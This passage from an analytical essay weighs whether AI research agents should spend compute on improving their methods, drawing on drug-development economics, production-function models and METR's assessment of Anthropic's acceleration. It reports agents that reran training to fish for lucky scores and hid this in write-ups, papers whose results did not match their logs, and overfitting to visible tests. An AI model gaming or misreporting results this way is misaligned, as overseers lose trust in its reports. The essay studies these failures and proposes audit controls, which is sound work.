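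Timing is another problem, because development takes eight to ten years from the first human trial to approval. Many drugs that finished Phase III by 2016 must therefore have entered trials before the reform began around 2010. Also, a company that reforms after an unusually bad period would probably have improved without the reform. OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* compares drug research to a lottery in which unusual results tend to return to the industry average. AstraZeneca's success rate was 13.2%, slightly below the average, in Schuhmacher and colleagues' figures for 2006 to 2022, which start at Phase I and include years before the reform.

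An AI lab that changed its agents' prompts, tools and gates all at once would have the same difficulty explaining an improvement. Unlike a drug company, it could rerun old projects with one change at a time.

### What failed drugs are worth

The cost formula counts a failed project only as an expense. In *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, Frankel, Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou (2025) tried to measure what failures contribute to later drugs.

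The researchers followed 17,630 small-molecule candidates that companies investigated in the United States. Of these, 7,938 entered human trials and 1,379 won approval. They linked related drugs using the Tanimoto score, which measures how much chemical structure two molecules share, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). A drug's novelty is 1 minus its highest score against any earlier drug that had entered trials. A drug counts as an earlier drug's successor if the two score above 0.75, its preclinical work began after the earlier drug entered trials, and no still earlier drug is similar enough to count as its predecessor instead.

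For example, safety concerns halted the trial of Proellex, a drug for uterine fibroids. The drug never reached the market, but it had five successors. One of them, Ella, won approval and is now on the World Health Organization's list of essential medicines.

Across the whole sample, an approved drug's successors earn almost $30 million a year on average, compared with about $6 million for the successors of an unapproved drug. But there are so many more unapproved drugs that their successors earn more in total, over $16 billion a year against about $10 billion. (Some of the unapproved drugs are still in development, so not all of them are failures.)

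A failure can also suggest what to try instead. An earlier version of the paper by Frankel and colleagues describes an HIV vaccine trial halted in 2013. The vaccine used loops of DNA, which often broke down before reaching the cell nucleus. This pointed researchers toward mRNA, which doesn't need to reach the nucleus, and toward protective packaging for it. The COVID-19 vaccines from Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech use both.

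#### Why standard measures undervalue novel projects

Novel drugs fail more often. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty is associated with a 14% lower chance of getting from Phase II to Phase III, but also with 32% more revenue from successors. A net present value for the drug alone leaves out that revenue because it comes later and belongs to other projects.

In Frankel and colleagues' model, what distinguishes the two kinds of drug is how much a company knows about them. It can screen out some bad incremental drugs at the start because it knows about similar ones. It can't do this with a novel drug, but developing one makes related drugs easier to screen later, whether or not the first one succeeds. Developing a novel drug is therefore worthwhile when

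direct profit + β · μ · α · Δ > 0.

Here μ is the expected number of related projects, Δ is the extra profit better information brings to each one, α is the share of those projects the company itself will get to pursue, and β discounts for the delay.

For instance, a novel project might have an expected direct loss of 10 but produce information that brings a gain of 15 on each of two related projects. With a discount factor of 0.8, that information is worth 24 if the company gets to use all of it, so the project is worth 14. If rivals pursue half the related projects, the project is worth only 2, and if they pursue three quarters, it loses 4.

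Drug companies seem to put a low value on this learning. Among preclinical candidates for the same disease in the same period, an increase of one standard deviation in novelty is associated with a 15% lower chance of entering trials. Among approved drugs, the same increase is associated with about $108 million more revenue a year. Frankel and colleagues conclude that companies hold novel drugs to a higher standard and develop only those with unusually good sales prospects. About half of the revenue from successor drugs goes to rivals, and companies favor novelty less in more competitive areas. Companies that apply higher discount rates also favor novelty less, though few disclosed their rates.

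These findings are correlational and depend on the assumption that novel and incremental drugs start out equally good. If novel ideas included more failures and more blockbusters, approved novel drugs would earn more even if companies treated both kinds alike. That wouldn't easily explain why the pattern varies with competition and discount rates, but the researchers can't rule it out. They also measured only revenue because they had no cost data.

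The value of learning could be higher for an AI lab because it can run both the first project and all the related ones, so α could be close to 1. But agents benefit from earlier failures only if they can look them up, for example in a shared list of errors like the one Au and colleagues added.

### Investing in a discovery platform

In the drug industry, the closest parallel to improving methods is investing in a discovery platform, the tools and disease models that a company uses to find and test many drugs. A drug earns revenue directly, while a platform usually earns its return through the projects that use it. In the compute example, a better screening test that cuts the compute per success from 500 to 300 units saves 200 per success. If developing the test takes 1,000 units, the lab recovers that compute after five successes, or about 100 ideas. A lab that expects to screen only 30 ideas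 should spend the compute on screening them instead.

The OECD essay argues that a platform's most important quality is predictive validity, meaning how well its ranking of candidates matches the ranking that tests in patients would give. The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even as chemistry, screening and DNA sequencing became far cheaper. According to the essay, this happened because companies' disease models became worse at showing which candidates would work, while the companies got better at producing and testing them.

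Suppose a lab tests several ideas and picks the one with the best score. If scores and true values follow bell curves, the expected true value of the chosen idea depends on how many ideas the lab tested and how strongly scores correlate with true values. This expected value is measured in standard deviations above the average.

| Correlation between score and true value | Best of 10 ideas | Best of 1,000 ideas |
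|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 1.30 |
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 2.59 |

Doubling the correlation helps about as much as testing 100 times as many ideas. Since agents can already generate ideas with very little compute, this suggests a lab with compute for improving methods should consider using it on better tests before building a better idea generator.

Drug companies have weak incentives to develop better disease models. Once a new model has led to a drug that works in early trials, rivals can pursue the same mechanism without paying for the model. In 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials based on results from laboratory models that, according to the essay, nearly everyone involved thought inadequate. An AI lab can more easily keep a better test to itself, and it benefits every time its agents use that test.

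Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that AI-enabled drugs from small companies recently succeeded in Phase I 75% of the time, well above the rate for comparable drugs. They did about as well as the others in Phase II, so AI doesn't seem to be just getting weak drugs through Phase I. The sample is small, and success rates for the industry as a whole haven't changed. Improving only the first stage also saves little in the compute example, where raising its success rate from 25% to 40% reduces the compute per success only from 500 to about 463.

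### How AI research differs

#### Experiments are fast and cheap

Drug trials take years, and the gaps between trials grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Autoresearch runs about a hundred experiments a night. An AI lab can therefore decide more often whether to continue a project, and it can estimate success rates from its own recent projects rather than from industry averages. Developing a new model is closer to developing a drug, because a full-scale training run is slow and expensive, like a Phase III trial.

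Experiments that take little compute also make it easier to pass a gate by luck. A useless change with a 5% chance of passing a test has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent tries. A drug company can rarely afford to repeat a large trial until it gets the answer it wants, but an agent can rerun an experiment overnight until it passes. A gate for agents needs a limit on attempts or a final test on fresh problems.

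#### One model may propose every idea

Portfolios work best when projects fail for different reasons. *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* calculates how many programs are needed for a 90% chance of at least one success. It estimates that about 2% of programs on a new biological target lead to a licensed drug. If programs are independent, the chance that all N fail is 0.98ᴺ, so 114 programs are needed.

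Ideas from a single language model are unlikely to be independent. Wen and colleagues' agents soon converged on a few approaches when nobody gave them separate directions, and Cai and colleagues' agents each tended to stay with one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model's whole approach to a problem is wrong and every idea fails, and that otherwise each idea has a 4% chance of success. The average chance is still 2%, but 114 ideas now have only about a 50% chance of producing a success, and generating more ideas can't raise it above 50%. Using a different model or having people assign different directions might raise that limit.

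A shared error in the estimates does similar damage. *The Health of Nations Fund* (2026) simulates a fund that invests in many drug projects. Lowering the success rates in every phase by a tenth cut the fund's average annual return on equity from 12.0% to 10.3%. Holding more projects would not have prevented this, because the lower rates applied to all of them.

An advantage of correlation is that each failure reveals more about the remaining ideas. In the example with the even chance, 50 failures in a row raise the probability that the whole approach is wrong from 50% to about 89%, and the next idea's chance of success falls from 2% to less than 0.5%. If the ideas were independent and each was known to have a 2% chance, the same 50 failures would leave the next one's chance at 2%. A lab whose ideas all come from one model should therefore be quicker to abandon a whole family of ideas than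 a drug company with a varied portfolio.

#### No regulator stands at the gate

Regulators approve about nine in ten of the drug applications they review, but they influence development earlier, because a company that needs approval has to run trials that the regulator will accept as evidence. By contrast, no outside body has to approve a new search procedure before a lab's agents adopt it, and the same agent may propose the change, run the test and report the score.

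Drug trials in the United States also have to go into a public registry, which let Schuhmacher and colleagues count the drugs that never won approval. A lab that wants similar figures for its own research would have to register each attempt to improve a method, and the criteria for stopping it, before the work starts. Otherwise, its records will probably contain mostly the attempts that worked, and its estimates of future success will be too high.

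## Whether gains compound or run short of experiment compute

Much cheaper chemistry and screening didn't give drug companies more approvals per dollar. Better agents could similarly disappoint an AI lab if another part of the research is the bottleneck. An improved agent may write code faster and propose better ideas, but an experiment that needs 100 GPU-hours will still need that much compute. The main factual disagreement is that people who would invest early in improving methods expect such an agent to get more out of each experiment, so that gains compound, while people who would mostly run current methods expect it to end up waiting for results.

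### What ten times the labor is worth

Economists approach such questions with a production function, a formula for the output that a given set of inputs yields. For AI research, the inputs are research labor L, meaning the thinking and coding that people or agents do, and experiment compute K:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight γ sets how much compute matters relative to labor. The elasticity of substitution σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Because σ does not depend on the amounts of K and L, the formula is called a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. Labor and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits what the other can do. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^γ · L^(1 − γ).

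The next table shows how research output changes when labor grows and experiment compute doesn't. Both inputs start at 1 with equal weight, so output also starts at 1.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labor | Output with 100 times the labor | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30 | no limit |

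If experiment compute also grew tenfold, output would grow tenfold in every row. With experiment compute fixed, an improvement that makes an agent ten times as good at research could have an m anywhere from 1.2 to 4.3 in the break-even rule.

### Dividing compute between the agent and its experiments

An automated researcher splits one compute budget between inference, which supplies its labor, and experiments. If an agent does best with an equal split, and an improvement then makes each unit of inference supply ten times as much labor, the best ratio of inference to experiments changes from 1 to 10^(σ − 1).

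| σ | Best share for inference | Output with the old split | Output with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 1.82 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 50% | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 91% | 4.33 | 5.50 |

If labor and experiments are complements, a better agent should use a smaller share of its compute for thinking and a larger share for experiments. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiments (σ) is 0.5, even an infinitely skilled agent could only quadruple its original output, and only by giving nearly all the compute to experiments.

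For small improvements, σ hardly matters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) uses a standard result: if a lab divides its spending well, a 1% increase in an input raises output by 1% times that input's share of spending. For an agent that uses 20% of its compute on inference and 80% on experiments, making inference 10% more productive raises output by about 2%, while getting 10% more experiments from the same compute raises it by about 8%. Such an agent should probably start by improving its experiments, for example by stopping hopeless ones sooner or testing ideas on smaller models.

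Labs have been giving agents more compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote an OpenAI statement from July 2026 that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The formula predicts a rising share if agents can substitute for experiments. But the share must have started at 1% or less to grow 100-fold, and agents were taking over coding that people used to do. The increase may show only that agents can replace human labor, not that they can replace experiments.

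### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how four companies responded to changing prices. They put together 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that decade. If a company minimizes its costs, its research compute K and staff H should follow

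ln(K/H) = σ · ln(wage/price of compute) + constant,

so the more strongly compute per employee responds to relative prices, the higher σ is. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

Their second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. If researchers have to test ideas near the scale of the largest models, progress depends on how many such tests they can afford. Frontier models grew so fast that each test became more expensive relative to wages, even as compute got cheaper. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor adds nothing without extra experiments.

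The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, which especially weakens the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute that year.

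The first estimate is also uncertain. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the inputs mild complements. With only the years from 2020 onward, it was 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be above or below 1. The second estimate stayed near or below zero in all their checks. Nearly all the data also date from when people did the research, and agents might use scarce experiments better or worse.

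Much depends on whether small experiments predict results at large scale, and the evidence from autoresearch and Anthropic's $18,000 project is mixed. An agent assigned a small problem, such as speeding up a five-minute training script, may never need a frontier-scale experiment.

A direct test would deliberately vary labor and experiment compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of each, perhaps using AI labor to save money. The changes would have to be large. In the equal-weight example, doubling labor alone raises output to 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and to 1.46 if σ is 2, a difference that noise could easily hide. A tenfold increase in labor would raise output to 1.82 or 4.33, which would be much easier to tell apart.

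### Ideas that get harder to find

Compounding can also fade because the easy ideas run out. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of algorithms A improves each day by

θ · A^φ · F^λ.

F is the research effort from the CES formula, and θ sets the overall pace. The exponent φ describes how earlier progress affects later progress, and λ is at most 1 because researchers may duplicate each other's work. Once agents do the research, better algorithms also increase the supply of labor, because the same inference compute does more work.

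With compute fixed, explosive progress requires φ > 1 when σ < 1, φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 when σ = 1, and φ + λ > 1 when σ > 1. Whitfill and Wu consider the first condition fairly implausible because it would allow human researchers to produce an explosion without AI.

We can see how much σ matters over time by setting φ to 0 and λ to 1, so that each unit of research effort always adds the same amount to A. We give labor and experiments equal weight, and A starts at 1 and grows at 5% a day at first.

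| σ | Quality of algorithms after 40 days | After 200 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 18 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 36 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 90 |

After 40 days the three cases are nearly the same, but after 200 days the highest is five times the lowest. σ therefore matters little for an agent with a month of work ahead of it, but it does matter for a lab planning for years. Even when σ is 2, daily growth slows from 5% toward 1.25%, whereas the invest-then-produce model assumes a constant percentage growth rate.

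Historical evidence suggests that ideas get harder to find. Bloom and colleagues (2020), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that industries from agriculture to semiconductors needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate. AI seems similar so far. By the estimates Cunningham and colleagues use, the efficiency of AI algorithms roughly tripled each year, but so did research inputs.

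They then ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up without growth in compute or staff. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Making algorithms about 15% more efficient raises a model's score by one point. Since efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort, 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more effort. Progress can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

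Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual return per point by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. AI's help with engineering was close to zero when the older model came out in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain. That is about 9% per point, compounded, well below the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true return even lower. But they also think the return per point has been rising, so the recent return could be near the threshold even if the average is not.

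Progress may also come in spurts if agents can improve only some parts of training. If two necessary processes each use half the compute, making one of them ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55%, and even eliminating its compute use cuts the total only to 50%. Progress then nearly stops until agents can improve the other process.

### Twice the rate of progress at Anthropic

The most detailed look inside a company comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*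 (2026) adds that METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. (In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for such acceleration.)

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other non-AI factors probably contributed in late 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

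METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take METR's word on the point that divides the two camps in the dispute over experiments.

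### From a doubling of progress to ten times the labor

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers if overall progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

The inference starts from the assumption that a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and that only algorithmic progress has sped up. If algorithms used to contribute 60% of the growth in capability and training compute 40%, doubling the growth rate requires algorithms to improve about 2.7 times as fast as before. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

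Next, Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labor and experiment compute matter about equally. If experiment compute stays on its old path, research output rises with the square root of labor, so a 2- to 3-fold speedup in output implies a 4- to 9-fold speedup in labor.

The last assumption is that ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human staff grows no faster than before, so AI has to contribute more and more to keep progress at its doubled rate. Cotra estimates that the labor speedup reaches about ten after several months, but calls the figure very uncertain. A speedup of ten means that researchers work as if they had ten days for every one, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

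The choice of σ matters a great deal in the second step, as the CES formula with equal weights shows.

| σ | Labor speedup needed to double research output | To triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | out of reach | impossible |
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.1 |

Cotra's inference can't show that experiments aren't a bottleneck, because it starts from the assumption that σ is 1. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, instead reasons from the speedup, arguing that if extra labor has already doubled the pace of progress, the strictest versions of the bottleneck view must be wrong. Davidson still thinks experiment compute could become a bottleneck somewhat later.

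That argument works only if labor alone produced the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more experiment compute. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress through labor alone therefore requires 3.5 times as much labor, but if experiment compute also doubles, labor only has to double. Tadepalli calculates that counting the growth in R&D compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

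METR's statement about training compute doesn't resolve this objection, because experiments also use compute. Anthropic's compute costs nearly quadrupled in a year, which is consistent with Tadepalli's account, but only growth beyond the earlier trend can explain an acceleration.

### How far to trust the figures

The estimate that progress has doubled depends on benchmark scores for well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely those scores track wider abilities. Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum score on many of the benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

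METR's estimates also vary with the method, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis choices, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If we use 1.4 instead of 2 and keep the 60% share for algorithms, the first two steps of Cotra's inference give a labor speedup of about 2.8 instead of 7.1.

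Some of Anthropic's own figures agree with METR's. In an August document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version of that document was just below two. Progress has probably sped up, but how much and why are much less certain.

Cotra also says that Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12, close to the calculated ten. This is weak support, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down, although the developers believed they had become faster. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small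 sample, coarse questions and framing.

The fourfold gain that staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview drew similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the claim to mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast, and calls that very unlikely. Code output is not a reliable measure either. Anthropic reports that its engineers each produce eight times as much code per day as they used to, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Agents also make it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before.

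### Why a faster company doesn't settle the question for one agent

Even a confirmed doubling of Anthropic's progress would not show that an agent should use compute to improve itself. The company's agents mostly write code and run experiments under human direction, and much of that work is production runs. Heavy use of agents can be worthwhile even if none of them ever improves its own code.

The company also has far more work that can benefit from an improvement. A change that takes 1,000 units of compute and makes later research 1% more productive is well worth making for a lab with a million units, but not for a single project with 5,000.

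A successful company can also use revenue from better models to buy more compute, which can relieve a shortage of compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop. An agent with a fixed budget can't get more compute this way, however good it becomes.

The acceleration is also a total, whereas the agent has to decide how to use the next unit of compute. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of compute to improve its agents and gains 500 units of output, 480 of them from the first 50 units of compute. The average return is high, but the second 50 units of compute added only 20 units of output, and each further unit yields less than half of what it would in production runs. An agent that kept putting compute into improvement because of the lab's overall success would lose output.

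A shortage of experiment compute at a frontier company wouldn't rule out investing compute in better methods elsewhere. Frontier companies run short partly because they need to test ideas on very large models. An agent that proves theorems or speeds up small programs can test an idea in minutes, so it may gain much more from better thinking.

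## How to check whether improvement spending pays

A lab's average return on improvement can't show whether one agent's next project is worth its compute, so someone has to check each project individually. The agent can write a report using very little compute, but recent tests suggest people shouldn't rely on it.

### What agents report about their own research

In October 2026, Epoch AI published early results from InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one that people recently invented. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each tried to beat a strong existing method with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither model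 had seen the SDPO paper.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved only 15% of the gain. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Their transcripts show that both knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both models also barely acknowledged the earlier work behind their new mechanisms, which they explained in detail even though the mechanisms had little effect. One task isn't enough to tell how often agents do this, but Owen and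 Bye's team had to check every result before it could use any of them.

An agent can also report honestly and still judge its work badly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and credits for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, and their code and logs contained no significant sign of hidden or misreported results. They also dropped attractive claims that their experiments didn't support.

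The two agents failed at deciding what to try and for how long. They began with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small datasets and abandoned them within ten hours. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could check the balance at any time and their own AI reviewer had never recommended acceptance. When outside AI reviewers disagreed, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

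An agent that improves methods in this way will reject good ideas after tests that are too small to detect their benefits. People therefore need to check some of the ideas the agent abandoned as well as those it adopted.

Some agents report their results much more accurately than others. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 117 computer science papers written by three coding agents with the agents' code and logs. The reported results didn't match those files in 5% of papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31% by Anthropic's Claude Code and 77% by Moonshot's Kimi Code. All three agents ran models from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. But EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (December 2026) describes a study in which 84% of 135 AI-written papers had integrity defects.

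### How chance flatters a useless method

Running a new method many times and keeping the best score produces an apparent gain even if the method is no better than the old one and both methods' scores vary from run to run along the same bell curve.

| Runs of the new method | Average best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance that the best run beats a single run of the old method |
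|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99% |

If the old and new methods both average 60 points with a standard deviation of 2, the best of ten runs of the new method will score about 63 on average. An agent that compares this run with one ordinary run of the old method will appear to have gained three points, even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone. Trying ten different changes, none of which helps, and reporting the best result has the same effect.

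Running the winner again removes the bias, because the new runs are independent of the lucky one. Measuring a small gain takes quite a few runs, though. With the usual 5% threshold for false positives, you need about 17 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of one standard deviation. For a gain half that size, you need about 64.

### A ledger the agent can't edit

No lab seems to have published a full audit of its work on improving methods. AI researchers already use some of the techniques such an audit would need, and they can borrow the rest from accounting, forecasting and drug development.

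An audit has to start with a compute ledger, which assigns every GPU-hour and token to production, improvement or evaluation. The agent shouldn't keep this ledger itself. The software that schedules jobs can record the GPU-hours each one uses, and the software that passes requests to the language model can count tokens. Both can refuse any job or request without a project code, which a person issues when the project starts. To add tokens to GPU-hours, the lab can convert the tokens using its own cost of running the model, since list prices may be much higher.

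The lab categorizes each run by its purpose. It also labels evaluation hours with the project code of the work they test, so that it can add them to that project's compute total. Otherwise, a change that takes little compute to write but a lot to test will seem to use far less than it does. In the SIFT experiments, for example, testing a new version of an agent took about 50 times as much compute as writing it.

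Some automated systems already keep the records needed for a ledger. *FARS* (2026) describes one that wrote 166 papers in its first public deployment and preserved the proposals, code, logs and results behind each one. Sorting the costs by purpose comes from company accounting. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks, in six categories, that make up research at a frontier AI company. A lab could use this list to divide its ledger more finely.

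Cost comparisons mean little without a good measure of the results. Zhang and colleagues spent about $9 on each paper their agents wrote, while FARS reportedly cost about $1,040 per paper. An automated reviewer that read only the manuscripts scored Claude Code's papers higher than FARS's, and Codex's nearly the same as FARS's. These scores imply that the simpler system is about a hundred times as cost-efficient, but the reviewer may be a poor judge of quality. It gave accepted conference papers an average score of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, while human reviewers' scores for the two groups differed by 1.52 points.

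### Forecasts and stopping conditions written in advance

Before an improvement project gets any compute, its sponsor should record how much compute it is expected to use, the expected gain and the chance of achieving that gain. The record should also state how much later work will use the result and what finding would end the project. Drug companies set similar conditions for their stage gates. Applying these conditions to method improvement is mostly extrapolation, although some agents already make similar decisions within a project. *AutoResearch* (2026), which describes a different system from Karpathy's, reports that its agent can recognize unreliable measurements and decide from the evidence whether to continue, revise or stop an experiment.

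Someone other than the agent has to enforce the condition. Kirgis and colleagues wanted their agents to explore for 48 hours before writing anything, but they let a subagent waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. Both agents still committed to an approach too early.

Once a project ends, the lab can score the forecast. A common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is

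(forecast probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the project succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, so lower is better. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators in writing before sharing any results, so nobody could later claim to have foreseen an outcome they hadn't predicted. The median respondent gave the agents a 30% chance of earning at least a weak acceptance and a 60% chance of finding something that interested the original authors. The agents didn't earn a weak acceptance but did find something that interested the original authors, so the median forecasts have Brier scores of 0.09 and 0.16. The respondents' forecasts about engineering were less accurate. Nine of the eleven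 who answered that question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents overcame every obstacle except one software bug.

An agent should also compare the size of its past gains with what it predicted. If its projects have delivered about half the predicted gain, it should enter a new forecast of 20% into the break-even rule as roughly 10%.

### Giving the old method the same compute

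To find out whether an improvement was worth developing, the lab runs an equal-compute comparison, in which the old method gets the whole budget that the new one used, including the cost of developing it. When many projects will use the new method, each has to bear only a share of that cost. If development and testing took C units of compute and W units of production will use the result, the old method should get

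1 + C/W

times as much compute per problem as the new one. For instance, a method that took 5,000 GPU-hours to develop and will serve 50,000 hours of production has to beat the old method running with 10% more compute.

The lab should test the old and new methods on problems not used in development, with several random seeds each. It should fix the number of runs beforehand so that nobody can stop when the results happen to look good. Running the old method at several budgets also gives a good estimate of the productivity factor m. If the old method needs 12% more compute to match the new one's score, m is 1.12.

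One agent's lead over another can depend on whether they are compared after equal time or equal compute. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's research agent AIRA2 on 30 Kaggle contests, scoring it by its average percentile on the human leaderboard. After a day, AIRA2 scored 81.5 and its strongest rival 72.7, but AIRA2 ran on eight GPUs and the rival on one. After three hours, when AIRA2 had used the same 24 GPU-hours as the rival used in a day, it scored 71.7, with a standard error of 3.5, so the two were about level. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design AIRA2 for compute efficiency. The scores also don't account for the compute used to develop the agents.

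The old method also has to be able to use its extra compute well. In the same experiments, with a slightly older model, a single GPU reached 63.5 after three days. Eight GPUs that each started every solution from scratch reached 65.2, and eight that built on one another's solutions reached 76.0. A lab that gave the old method eight times the compute, but only for separate attempts, would greatly underestimate what the method could do.

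AI researchers already compare methods at equal compute, but they rarely count the compute spent developing the new method. The tests of harness rewriting on Terminal-Bench did count it, and repeated attempts with the old harness did better than rewriting it.

### Keeping the test away from the agent

An agent that can see its test may produce something that works only on that test. Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026) describes a study in which AI systems built agents for 25 tasks. Systems that scored above 90 on the examples they could see averaged 9.9 on unseen tests. The drop came partly from solutions that fitted only the examples and partly from programs that failed to run.

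AIRA2 uses a method called Hidden Consistent Evaluation, which fixes the split of the labeled data before the search begins. The agents train their models on 80% of the data. Another 10% provides the scores that guide the search, and the last 10% is used to choose which solution to submit. The agents can't see the labels in either of the two smaller sets. They hand over a solution, separate software runs it in its own environment, and they get back only a score.

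| Who measured the scores | After one day | After three days |
|---|---|---|
| Separate software, on hidden data | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| The agents themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |

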